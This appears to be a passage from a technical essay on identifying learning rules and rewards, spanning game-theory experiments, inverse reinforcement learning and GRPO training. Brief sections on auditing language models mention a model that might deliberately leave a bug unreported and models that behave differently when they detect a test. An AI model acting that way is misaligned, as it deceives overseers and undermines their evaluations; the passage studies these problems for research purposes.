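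A single person may also use more than one rule. Salmon's *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games* reports a later experiment whose results suggest that people change their decision rule over time. In *Part-Time Bayesians*, a study of how people respond to success and failure, most decision makers relied partly on reinforcement and partly on Bayesian updating, which revises beliefs according to the laws of probability. Letting parameters vary between people does not solve this problem if the model still assumes each person's rule stays the same.

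### After play has settled

More rounds only help while players are still learning. Once players choose the best action every time, their choices look the same whether they learn quickly or slowly and whether their memory is good or bad. Cabrales and García-Fontes point out that simple games and clever players make this worse, because play settles almost immediately.

Players can also settle into choosing at random. In matching pennies, theory predicts that both players will choose each side half the time. In EWA, a player with a λ of 0 does this too, because attractions then don't affect choices. Ichimura and Bracht show that none of the other parameters can be identified in that case.

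The problem is nearly as bad when λ is slightly above 0. In the earlier one-round example, where λ was 0.5, a player with a δ of 0 had an 88% chance of repeating the choice, and a player with a δ of 1 had a 27% chance. If λ is 0.01, the chances are 51% and 49.5%, and telling the players apart would take thousands of such choices. Ichimura and Bracht found that many combinations of λ and δ fitted almost equally well as long as their product stayed the same. They recommend estimating the product directly, which makes the calculation more stable but doesn't reveal δ.

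This may explain why Camerer and Ho concluded that Mookherjee and Sopher's matching-pennies experiments could not be used to distinguish the two kinds of learning. Ichimura and Bracht think the volunteers may have been playing close to the theoretical prediction, in which case the game was a poor choice for comparing the rules within EWA.

Settled play can also be misleading. In a coordination game, players whose past experience never fades can lock into one of several stable outcomes. Cabrales and García-Fontes explain that players with high sensitivity are very likely to end up at the outcome nearest to where they started, while players with low sensitivity do so less often. A researcher who watches one group settle near its starting point will therefore estimate a high sensitivity, even if the group got there by luck. To correct the mistake, the researcher has to watch other groups, some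 of which will settle elsewhere if sensitivity is low; watching the same group for longer won't help.

After players' behavior has settled, changing the situation can make it informative again. Shachat and Swarthout describe a 1961 experiment by Lieberman in which volunteers played 200 rounds against the experimenter. For the first 100 rounds, the experimenter used the mixture of moves that game theory recommends, then switched, without telling the volunteers, to one they could exploit. They initially chose the best response about 20% of the time, rising to about 70% by the end.

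### Experiments that separate the rules

Researchers can choose games in which the theories they want to compare predict different behaviour. Cason and colleagues made two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, "Dumb". In the first, winning pays 120 and a tie 90, and in the second, winning pays 150 and a tie 60. Both versions have the same equilibrium (where neither player can gain by changing strategy), in which players choose Dumb half the time, even though it is never the best reply to any single move.

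Equilibrium theory predicts that players will choose Dumb equally often in both games. Fictitious play predicts that behaviour will approach the equilibrium in the second game but move away from it in the first, where players should cycle through rock, paper and scissors and eventually abandon Dumb. Cason and colleagues also made the stakes two and a half times higher for some groups. In the first game, higher stakes should move players further from equilibrium if they learn by stochastic fictitious play, but closer to it according to a leading theory of noisy equilibrium.

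Players chose Dumb least often in the first game with high stakes, and their behaviour there was also furthest from equilibrium, as the learning theory predicted. But they still chose Dumb at a rate well above zero. The experiment is good evidence that people were learning in a way that equilibrium theories don't account for. It doesn't show that they were forming beliefs, and Bland's estimates from the same data are much closer to choice reinforcement.

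Another approach is to record what information players ask for, since two learning rules that predict the same choice can predict different requests. In *Learning in network games*, Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2018) had volunteers play a four-action game for 20 rounds against their neighbours in a small network. Between rounds, the volunteers could ask for information, such as what their neighbours had done or earned. A choice-reinforcement learner needs only their own results, while someone who responds to the neighbours' last moves has to find out what those moves were.

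When Kovářík and colleagues analysed the choices without the requests, their estimates supported some rules that the volunteers could not have been using, because the volunteers had never asked for the information those rules require. With the requests included, choice reinforcement and responding to the neighbours' last moves best described most decisions. The learning rule depended on the situation as well as on the person. People with one neighbour more often responded to that neighbour's last move, while people with several relied more on reinforcement.

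Another source of confusion is that when two people play each other, each is learning from someone whose behaviour is also changing. Replacing one player with a computer that follows a rule the researcher knows leaves only one unknown learner.

Shachat and Swarthout fitted two models, EWA and a version of choice reinforcement, to games between people, then had new volunteers play against computers that used the fitted models. The computers did not react to their opponents as people did. When a volunteer's choices departed from equilibrium, the computers moved steadily towards the best response, but by too little to increase their earnings significantly. The volunteers did not adjust as smoothly, and when they noticed a weakness they were more likely to go straight to the best response. A model can therefore fit the data from ordinary games and still be wrong about how a player would react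 to a new opponent.

### Checkpoint curves averaged over many tasks

Developers often plot a model's average score over many tasks at successive checkpoints. These economists studied people and simulated players, so applying their results to such curves is an argument by analogy. An important difference is that developers know the procedure that updates the model, because they wrote it. They don't know how quickly it changes each behaviour in a particular model, or what the model comes to aim at.

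A rising average score seems to be weak evidence about what is happening inside a model, because different learning rules could produce similar curves. Training might be strengthening habits that happened to earn reward, or the model might be getting better at predicting what the grader wants. Individual responses could be more informative. For example, researchers could train the model on a task where a habit and a correct prediction would lead to different answers, then examine how its behaviour changes.

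Averaging over tasks creates the same problem as pooling over people. Suppose a model starts with a 50% success rate on two tasks, and each update raises its log-odds of success by 0.04 on one task and 0.005 on the other. The model learns at a constant rate on both tasks, but the curve of its average success rate does not show this.

| Update | Fast task | Slow task | Average | Log-odds of average |
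|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 98% | 62% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 100% | 73% | 87% | 1.9 |

Learning seems to slow sharply after the first 100 updates if a researcher looks only at the average. They might conclude that the reward had become less important to the model, when in fact the fast task had little room left to improve. Hopkins (1995), in *Learning, Matching and Aggregation*, found a related effect in large populations of players, whose combined behaviour could change in a qualitatively different way from any individual's. Researchers should therefore plot tasks separately, or at least estimate how much their learning speeds differ.

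AI researchers can partly avoid the problem of small samples. An economist sees a person make one choice in round 12 and can't repeat the round, but an AI researcher can give the same checkpoint a task thousands of times and measure its success rate almost exactly. Repeating the task doesn't remove the effect of luck on the whole training run. A single run may settle on a behaviour that another run with the same settings would not, much as a group of players can settle on one outcome, so researchers need several runs to learn what the training recipe tends to produce.

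Once a model solves a task every time, later checkpoints reveal little about how it learned the task. If a training curve averages results across tasks and the model already solves many of them every time, changes in the curve mostly reflect the few it does not. The most useful checkpoints are probably those saved while behaviour was still changing, or new ones saved after researchers change the reward and continue training.

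## What finished behaviour leaves open about reward

Once training ends, a model's behaviour stops changing, and researchers can observe it for as long as they like. The main reason to study checkpoints as well is that these observations may not be enough to establish what the model aims at.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The researcher starts with a policy, which gives the chance of each action in each situation. They assume the policy is the best one for some reward and look for that reward, which becomes a candidate for the agent's objective. Ng and Russell found that many rewards typically remain possible even when the researcher knows the whole policy.

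### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it only breaks ties, and the agent's real reward need not be the one it selects.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious change with the same effect, potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state the agent can be in. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, its reward becomes

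new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

Suppose a task has three states: a start, a middle and an end. At the start, the agent can wait or move to the middle. From the middle, it can go back or move on to the end, where the task finishes. It receives 10 for reaching the end and nothing for any other move, and γ is 0.9. The middle has a potential of 10, and the other two states have a potential of 0.

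| Move | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Start to middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Middle to end | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |

The new reward gives 9 for reaching the middle and nothing for reaching the end, but the best policy is the same. Going straight to the end is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the old reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the new one. The agent can't gain by going back and forth, because each return to the start gives a reward of −10. On any route, leaving a state cancels the potential the agent gained by entering it.

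Ng and colleagues proved that any change to the reward other than scaling and potential shaping can alter the best policy in some environment. In a single known environment, though, many other changes leave the best policy unchanged. For example, if the agent also received a penalty of 3 for going back from the middle, the best policy would still be to go straight to the end.

Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping if the task never ends, but it may change the best policy if the task can end. With 2 added to every old reward in the example, waiting forever at the start is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while going to the end is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. Constants can also matter while an agent is still learning.

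Watching an agent learn does not always reveal whether its reward includes shaping. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a shaped reward can make the same updates throughout learning as one with the original reward and different starting estimates. A researcher who doesn't know the starting estimates therefore can't use those updates to tell which reward the learner has.

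### What mistakes reveal

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward than a perfect one, if it makes fewer mistakes when they would lose it more reward. Suppose the agent's log-odds of choosing one move over another are 0.2 times the difference in their value. In the middle state, moving on is worth 10 and going back is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent moves on 59% of the time. A fine of 3 for going back would raise this to 73%, but it had no effect on the perfect agent. The shaped reward in the table still gives 59%.

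Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that this holds in general. If the researcher knows how noisy the agent is, its choices determine the scale of the reward but not the potentials. If the noise is unknown, the choices don't determine the scale either, because, as in the models of games, doubling the payoffs and halving the sensitivity leaves every choice unchanged.

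Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the gap by counting. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The chances of the four actions in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. Ten numbers remain free, one for each state. For one common type of noisy agent, every reward that fits has the form

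reward = noise × ln(chance of the action) + value of the state − γ × expected value of the next state

The "value" of a state is what the agent expects to gain from there onwards. A researcher can assign any values to the states and still compute a reward that leads to exactly the observed behaviour, because the agent's choices depend only on the sum of an action's immediate reward and what the agent expects to gain afterwards. Economists reached this result first. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002.

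### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues judge ambiguity about a reward by what the researcher plans to do with the reward. To train a second agent on the same task in the same environment, a researcher can use any reward that has the same best policy as the original. Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires knowing the reward much more precisely.

Suppose a button leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. Pressing it is worth 5 on average whether the rewards for red and blue are 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. If someone rewires the button to always lead to the red room, pressing it is worth 10, 5 or 0 respectively. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, and the probabilities of the outcomes change, the old behaviour may place no limit on what the action is worth in the new environment.

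The same problem arises in games. If an opponent always mixes its moves in the same proportions, a player's choices depend only on each action's average payoff against that mixture. According to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the exact payoffs can therefore be impossible to recover from observing one fixed pair of policies.

A new environment may also allow moves that the agent could not make before. If a door opened directly from the start to the end in the three-state example, an agent that receives 10 for reaching the end by any route would use it, while an agent that receives 9 for reaching the middle and nothing for reaching the end would ignore it. Applying the shaping formula to the new move would give the second agent 10 for using the door, so both agents would use it, but nothing in the old behaviour shows that the second agent's reward extends to new moves in this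 way. Similarly, researchers could not tell what the CoinRun agent was pursuing until they moved the coin.

Observing an agent in several environments can remove much of this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward up to an added constant, if the agent has the same reward in both and the environments differ enough in where actions lead or in the discount factor. In the three-state example, if the discount factor γ fell to 0.5, the noisy agent would move on from the middle state 82% of the time under the old reward and 75% under the new one.

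Their proof assumes that the researcher knows the agent's policy in both environments, its discount factors and how noisy its choices are. If the environments are too similar, small errors in measuring the policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only one environment, but the researcher must know a policy that earns zero reward on average in every state. For example, knowing that going back from the middle earns zero would rule out the shaped reward, which gives −10 for that move.

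### When the decision procedure is unknown too

All of these results assume that the researcher knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that knowledge. They were thinking of people, whose mistakes are often systematic.

Behaviour comes from a reward and a decision procedure together. Observing the behaviour can at most show which pairs of reward and procedure would produce it. Any reward can belong to such a pair, because some procedure would turn it into the observed behaviour. In the extreme case, the procedure ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

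For example, each of the following descriptions perfectly fits an agent that always goes from the start to the middle and then to the end.

| Description | Decision procedure | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Choose the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving towards the end, 0 for other moves |
| Minimising | Choose the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving towards the end, 0 for other moves |
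| Indifferent | Move towards the end whatever the reward | 0 for every move |

More environments will not separate the maximiser from the minimiser. Reversing both the reward and the procedure leaves the behaviour unchanged everywhere.

Scientists often deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any program that contains a reward and a decision procedure can generate the behaviour by applying the procedure to the reward. A few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of the three descriptions in the table, so each description is nearly as short as the shortest explanation. Reversing both the true reward and the true procedure also takes very little code, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell the true reward from its opposite. These results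 depend on a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in most ordinary languages.

The last step is to conjecture that, for people, the true pair is considerably more complex than the descriptions in the table. The argument is that a full account of human error would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct decision procedure would have to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation alone can't supply.

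The proofs apply equally to an AI system, but the conjecture rests on facts about people, so it extends to AI only by analogy. A model's objective and decision procedure might both be fairly simple. Simplicity would still not rule out the opposite objective, but this matters less for predicting a model than for helping a person. A system that maximises a reward does the same things in every situation as one that minimises the opposite reward, so a developer who confuses the two will still predict the model correctly, but someone who tries to help a person and mistakes their reward for its opposite will do harm.

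Other confusions do affect predictions about AI. A model that fails to report a bug in a program may lack the skill to find it or may be aiming to leave it there. A more skilled version would find the bug in the first case but might still not report it in the second.

### How far extra assumptions help

The usual response is to assume that the agent is approximately rational. This excludes the minimiser, but it also makes a person's repeated mistakes count as evidence that they like the results. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more flexible approach that starts from a noisily rational procedure and adjusts it to fit the agent's systematic errors. It still relies on the agent being close to rational.

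Researchers can also learn an agent's decision procedure from tasks where they already know the reward, then use it to infer rewards elsewhere. This works only if the agent decides the same way in both sets of tasks. For an AI system, it also requires some tasks where researchers know the model's own objective, and knowing the training reward is not enough. Other researchers have estimated people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that work modelling human error in this way has treated people's policies as fixed over time.

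Economists accept a similar limit. Rust (2014) argues in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that data cannot distinguish between competing theories without additional assumptions, such as a particular mathematical form. For AI, developers' knowledge of the training algorithm might supply some of those assumptions.

### Recovering rewards from language models

Researchers have started to apply IRL to finished language models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover the reward by looking for one that scored the models' text from after this training higher than their text from before it. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

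The researchers kept a version of the recovered reward from each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight versions for the smaller model had similarly good scores, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. These versions came from successive rounds of one procedure, so the full range of rewards that fit is probably wider.

The ambiguity mattered little when Joselowitz and colleagues used a recovered reward to repeat the training. The smaller model's chance of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. Repeating the training is an undemanding use of a recovered reward, so it tolerates ambiguity. Joselowitz and colleagues also assumed that the models preferred what they wrote after training. A model that avoided toxic text only because it expected a grader to penalise it could have written the same text, so the accuracy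 figures measure how well the method recovered the training reward but don't establish the models' own objectives.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by giving extra weight to pairs of texts that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. They proved that stricter requirements on these pairs leave fewer possible rewards. But the researcher chooses how strict to be, and the requirements may exclude the true reward.

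Patel and colleagues' results show that a recovered reward can make better predictions and still be less accurate. On a standard measure of how well a reward separates preferred texts from others, where 1 is perfect, the best version of their new method scored 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding older method. But its reward was further from the true one, at a distance of 0.82 compared with 0.71, after correcting for scale and added constants. The version that came closest to the true reward, at 0.63, had used toxicity labels to find its errors. Patel and colleagues also caution that they studied only small models and one task, so the recovered reward may miss much of what a model has learned to prefer.

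*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes a method that estimates a probability for each possible reward and updates it as more data arrive. This shows how much uncertainty remains, but if two rewards predict the same behaviour, their relative probabilities depend entirely on the starting assumptions, no matter how much data is collected.

Language models may also recognise that someone is testing them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that identification results for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) typically assume that collecting the data does not affect the agent's policy. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a reward inferred from its test answers may describe only how it behaves in tests.

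## Estimating payoffs and the learning rule together

Economists who study learning in games usually take the payoffs as given and estimate the learning rule, while researchers who use IRL assume a decision procedure and estimate the reward. Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, estimated the learning rule and the utility function from the same choices. Xie knew how much money each outcome paid but not what that money was worth to the player (its utility), and assumed about utility only that more money is worth more.

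### A more general learning rule

Xie's model extends EWA. After each round, every action's attraction becomes

new attraction = (φ × old attraction + weight × utility) / N

As in EWA, N measures past experience and the chosen action has a weight of 1. But the player can remember the chosen action better or worse than the others, so φ has two values, φ1 for the chosen action and φ0 for the rest. The weight on an unchosen action is δ0 if its payoff would have been lower than the chosen action's, and δ1 otherwise. This allows for people who notice the gains they missed more than the losses they avoided.

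EWA is the special case in which φ1 equals φ0 and δ1 equals δ0. Another special case is payoff assessment learning, in which the player revises only the attraction of the chosen action.

### Why an added constant matters

As in EWA, the scale of utility and the sensitivity λ can't be estimated separately from choices, so Xie set λ to 1. If the same people play several games, fixing λ in one game is enough to measure how it differs in the others.

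By contrast, Xie proved that adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome generally changes the choices of people who are still learning, although it changes nothing in standard theories of choice. The constant makes no difference only if the player updates chosen and unchosen actions identically, by counting forgone payoffs in full and forgetting both kinds of action equally fast. Belief learning meets these conditions, but choice reinforcement doesn't.

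To see why, take two actions, A and B, with a single weight δ on forgone payoffs and N equal to 1. Suppose that c is added to every utility. When the player chooses A, A receives an extra c and B an extra δc, so A's lead over B grows by an extra (1 − δ)c. When the player chooses B, A's lead shrinks by the same amount. If the player chooses A with probability p_A and B with probability p_B, the expected extra change in A's lead is

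(1 − δ) × c × (p_A − p_B)

Xie explains the effect in words but does not give this formula, which follows from the update. If δ is below 1, a positive constant reinforces whichever action the player already chooses more often, and a negative one pushes the player back towards an even split.

The effect can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose that a player with a δ of 0 and perfect memory chooses A 80% of the time, although A is worth 4 and B is worth 6. A's lead grows by an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 per round. If we subtract 5 from both utilities, A is worth −1, B is worth 1, and A's lead shrinks by an average of 1 per round. The player prefers B by the same margin in both cases, but settles on A in the first and moves towards B in the second.

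Unequal memory has a similar effect, even if δ is 1. Suppose that both attractions already include c, and the player keeps 90% of the chosen action's attraction but only 70% of the other's. The constant c then raises the chosen action's attraction by 0.2c relative to the other's.

The constant also determines which payoffs count as successes and which as failures, because in choice reinforcement a positive payoff strengthens an action and a negative one weakens it. Researchers who equate utility with money assume that the dividing line is zero dollars, but someone who expected to earn 10 may regard a payoff of 1 as a failure. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, studied the effect of adding such a constant in experiments on people. Xie (2021), in *Empirical properties and identification of adaptive learning models in behavioral game theory*,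 treats the constant as one more unknown to estimate.

### When the choices reveal payoffs

Because the constant affects how people learn, their choices while learning contain information about it. Behaviour after learning has ended often reveals nothing about such a constant, so observing an agent while it learns can reveal more about its payoffs than observing it afterwards.

Xie first showed that three rounds of play are enough to identify the memory parameters φ1 and φ0 if there are unlimited players who all learn in the same way. Players with the same outcome in the latest round receive the same new credit, so any differences between them come from what they remember. This step does not require knowing the payoffs, and it works even if players care about what others earn.

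Unequal memory lets a researcher recover the utilities themselves. Suppose a player starts with attractions of zero, N stays at 1, φ1 is 0.9 and φ0 is 0.7. The player chooses A twice in a row, and the opponent makes the same move both times. Let *x* be the utility of A and *y* the credit that B receives each time, which is B's utility multiplied by δ0. The log-odds of choosing A are *x* − *y* after the first round and 1.9*x* − 1.7*y* after the second. If the researcher measures log-odds of 2 and then 4, the only solution is *x* = 3 and *y* = 1. The researcher can find B's utility in the same way from players who chose B. If that utility is 2, δ0 must be 0.5.

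This method fails when the two values of φ are equal. If both were 0.9, the second measurement would always be 1.9 times the first and would add no information. Xie proved that researchers can still recover the utilities if forgone payoffs don't count in full and the payoff table allows enough different comparisons. A game in which one player has three actions with different payoffs is often enough. A symmetric game with two actions is not, but researchers can solve this by running several versions with different payoffs.

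If memory is equal and forgone payoffs count in full, a researcher can identify only differences between utilities. The researcher could learn that a player values one outcome 2 units more than another, but not whether either counts as a success.

### A simulation with known answers

Xie tested the method on simulated players in a coordination game. The safe action always pays 4. The risky action pays 9 if the other player also chooses it, and 1 otherwise. The players valued money at its square root, so these payoffs were worth 2, 3 and 1 to them. Xie ran 100 simulated experiments, each with 1,000 players in fixed pairs who played for 50 rounds. The table shows the average estimates.

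| Parameter | True value | Utility assumed to equal money | Utility assumed to be the square root plus 2 | Utility estimated too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ0 (memory, unchosen action) | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| φ1 (memory, chosen action) | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| δ0 (weight on worse alternatives) | 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| δ1 (weight on better alternatives) | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

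Equating utility with money had little effect on the memory estimates but badly distorted the weights on forgone payoffs. A researcher who did this would conclude that players cared more about the worse alternatives they had avoided than about the better ones they had missed, when the opposite was true. Adding 2 to the correct utility function, which leaves its shape unchanged, also caused large errors.

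Averaged over 100 experiments, joint estimation recovered the utilities of the three payoffs as 0.99, 2.01 and 3.03, but individual estimates varied. The estimates of δ0 had a standard deviation of 0.14, which is large compared with the true value of 0.5. Salmon's simulations, in which researchers couldn't tell learning rules apart, had only 40 players.

Wrong utilities also led to wrong predictions when the learning parameters were right. Treating money as utility, Xie predicted that half the pairs would reach the better outcome, in which both take the risk, by about round 10. With the true utilities, players learned more slowly and fewer than half the pairs ever reached it.

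### A test on real players

Xie then applied the method to an experiment by Selten and Chmura, in which 864 students each played one of 12 two-action games for 200 rounds against changing opponents. Xie kept only the 463 who clearly responded to their opponents' previous moves, so the results describe only people who react to recent events.

The data were inconsistent with the assumption that utility equals money. The estimated utility function rose less steeply at higher payoffs, which indicates that players disliked risk. It was negative at a payoff of zero, so players treated earning nothing as a failure. Even the smallest positive payoff, 1 point, had a positive utility.

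The improvement in fit was statistically decisive but small. The model gave players' actual choices a typical probability of about 60.2% with money as utility and about 60.8% with estimated utility. Xie also fitted the models to games in which the players' payoffs added up to the same total, then predicted play in the other games, and vice versa. The full model predicted better than the restricted ones in both directions.

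The estimated weights on forgone payoffs, δ0 and δ1, were 2.6 and 3.2, compared with 1.8 and 2.2 when Xie equated utility with money. These weights mean little without the memory parameters. They don't show that people cared more about forgone payoffs than about received ones, because players carried over 92% of the chosen action's attraction to the next round and only 25% of the unchosen one's. If an action is worth *u* in every round, choosing it every time builds an attraction of about 12*u*, while never choosing it builds one of at most 4.2*u*. When Xie required equal memory for both actions, as in EWA, the estimated weight on forgone payoffs fell to 0.78.

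Xie estimated one utility function and one learning rule for all the players. Ignoring differences between people can bias such estimates, as Wilcox showed for simpler models.

### Constants in policy-gradient training

Xie's results apply to language-model training only by analogy, and an observer could use this approach to recover only the training reward, not the model's own objective. Developers usually know that reward, but outsiders who have only checkpoints may not.

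In REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, the model produces an answer, and the update makes that answer more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, which the model produces with probabilities p_A and p_B, and the update acts directly on the log-odds of A. Producing A raises the log-odds by the learning rate times A's reward times p_B. Producing B lowers them by the learning rate times B's reward times p_A.

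If p_A is 0.8 and we add 10 to every reward, each A raises the log-odds by an extra 2 and each B lowers them by an extra 8. The average effect is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, because the rarer answer's bigger steps exactly offset its rarity. In choice reinforcement, the constant adds the same amount to whichever action the player chooses, so the more frequent action gains.

The constant does not change the average step, but it can change where a run ends up. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied baselines, which are numbers subtracted from every reward before the update. They simulated a learner that chose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. It used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when it samples a rare action. With a baseline of −1, equivalent to adding 1 to both rewards, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action,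 depending on the step size. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have made every update favour the better action.

Chung and colleagues call the cause committal behaviour. If every reward is positive, trying any action makes it more likely, so an early run of bad choices can reinforce itself. Plain policy gradient is less prone to getting permanently stuck, but they found the constant still affected how quickly it committed to an action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the current average reward prevents natural policy gradient from getting stuck, mainly by making its updates less aggressive.

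An observer of plain policy-gradient training could therefore detect a constant added to the payoffs from individual steps, but not from the average step. To do so, the observer would need to know which answers the model produced between two checkpoints, or at least how much repeated runs from the same checkpoint vary.

### What GRPO removes

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which removes this evidence by subtracting the group's average score from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the grader in the earlier example of eight answers had awarded 110 and 100 instead of 1 and 0, the average would have been 102.5 and the standard deviation about 4.3, but the advantages would still have been about +1.7 and −0.6.

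In general, if every reward R becomes *a*R + *b*, with *a* positive, the average μ becomes *a*μ + *b* and the standard deviation σ becomes *a*σ. The new advantage is

(*a*R + *b* − *a*μ − *b*) / (*a*σ) = (R − μ) / σ

which is the old one. *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms this on saved groups of answers, where four such changes to the rewards left the updates the same apart from rounding errors. Some versions of GRPO add a small number to σ to avoid dividing by zero, so very small differences in reward can still depend on the scale.

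Learning speed and payoff gap were already hard to separate, and GRPO's design makes the first depend on the second. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, as an adaptive step size. If all the rewards double, the step size halves and the update stays the same.

Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. Older methods subtract this penalty from the reward, so larger rewards weaken its influence. *DeepSeekMath* applies the penalty separately, after normalising the rewards, so doubling the rewards doesn't change the penalty's influence, and their scale can't be inferred from it either.

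GRPO also normalises each prompt separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an answer gains by scoring higher than other answers to the same prompt, so a high score alone is not enough. If a grader gave 1 point for solving a mathematics problem and 1,000 for writing a polite email, training would be the same as if both were worth 1.

### Learning speed can mislead

Researchers can't reliably infer the scale of the reward from how quickly a model learns different tasks if the model is trained with GRPO. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what GRPO maximises when answers are either right or wrong. If *p* is the chance of a right answer to a question, REINFORCE increases the average of *p* across questions. GRPO, with large groups, increases the average of arcsin(√*p*), which rises most steeply when *p*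 is close to 0 or 1. GRPO therefore gives more weight to very hard and very easy questions than REINFORCE does.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 50% of the time and another 5%, and its log-odds of success on each can change independently. With groups of eight answers, formulas from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) imply that the log-odds initially rise about 5.3 times as fast on the easier question under Dr. GRPO, and about four times as fast under GRPO. A right answer earns the same reward on both questions, so neither ratio reflects a difference in value.

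On a large set of mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight answers have no effect on training because every answer in the group gets the same score. If all eight answers fail, training proceeds the same way whether the penalty for failure is 0 or 100.

The update can produce what looks like a preference. Models trained with GRPO often write longer and longer answers, which many researchers have taken as a sign of more advanced reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* offers another explanation. GRPO divides each answer's update by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per word than a short one. Removing both this division and the division by the standard deviation stopped answer length from growing out of control and made wrong answers much shorter.

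### What a training path can still show

The conclusions in the table are derived by combining Xie's work with the research on GRPO, and are not a published result. Xie did not study AI training, and the GRPO research does not cover what an observer could infer about the reward. The conclusions assume that the observer knows the update rule and can measure how likely each checkpoint is to give each answer.

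| Update | Constant added to all rewards | Scale of the rewards | Size of reward differences on separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Visible in individual steps, but not in the average step | Visible if the learning rate is known | Comparable |
| Dr. GRPO | Invisible | Visible if the learning rate is known | Comparable |
| GRPO | Invisible | Invisible | Not comparable |

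Even the comparisons marked as possible would be rough in practice, because training a network on one prompt also changes its answers to others.

Under GRPO, an observer can still learn how the reward ranks a model's answers to the same prompt. With three or more answers, the observer can also learn the relative distances between their scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of about −1.2, 0 and +1.2, while scores of 0, 1 and 10 become about −0.8, −0.6 and +1.4. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, the advantages reveal only which one scored higher.

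Many graders add up several scores, for example for accuracy and brevity. *GDPO* (2026) shows that GRPO can then hide differences in the totals, since a pair of answers with totals of 0 and 2 leads to the same update as a pair with totals of 0 and 1. The relative weight of the scores can still be visible, because *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling one score can reverse which answer GRPO favours. If accuracy is worth 2 points and brevity 1, a long right answer beats a short wrong one, and if the points are swapped it loses. To find out which score has more weight, an observer therefore needs prompts on which the model gives both long right answers and short wrong ones. Comparing how fast the model learns accuracy on some prompts and brevity on others would not help.

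## Recovering a reward from an agent that is still learning

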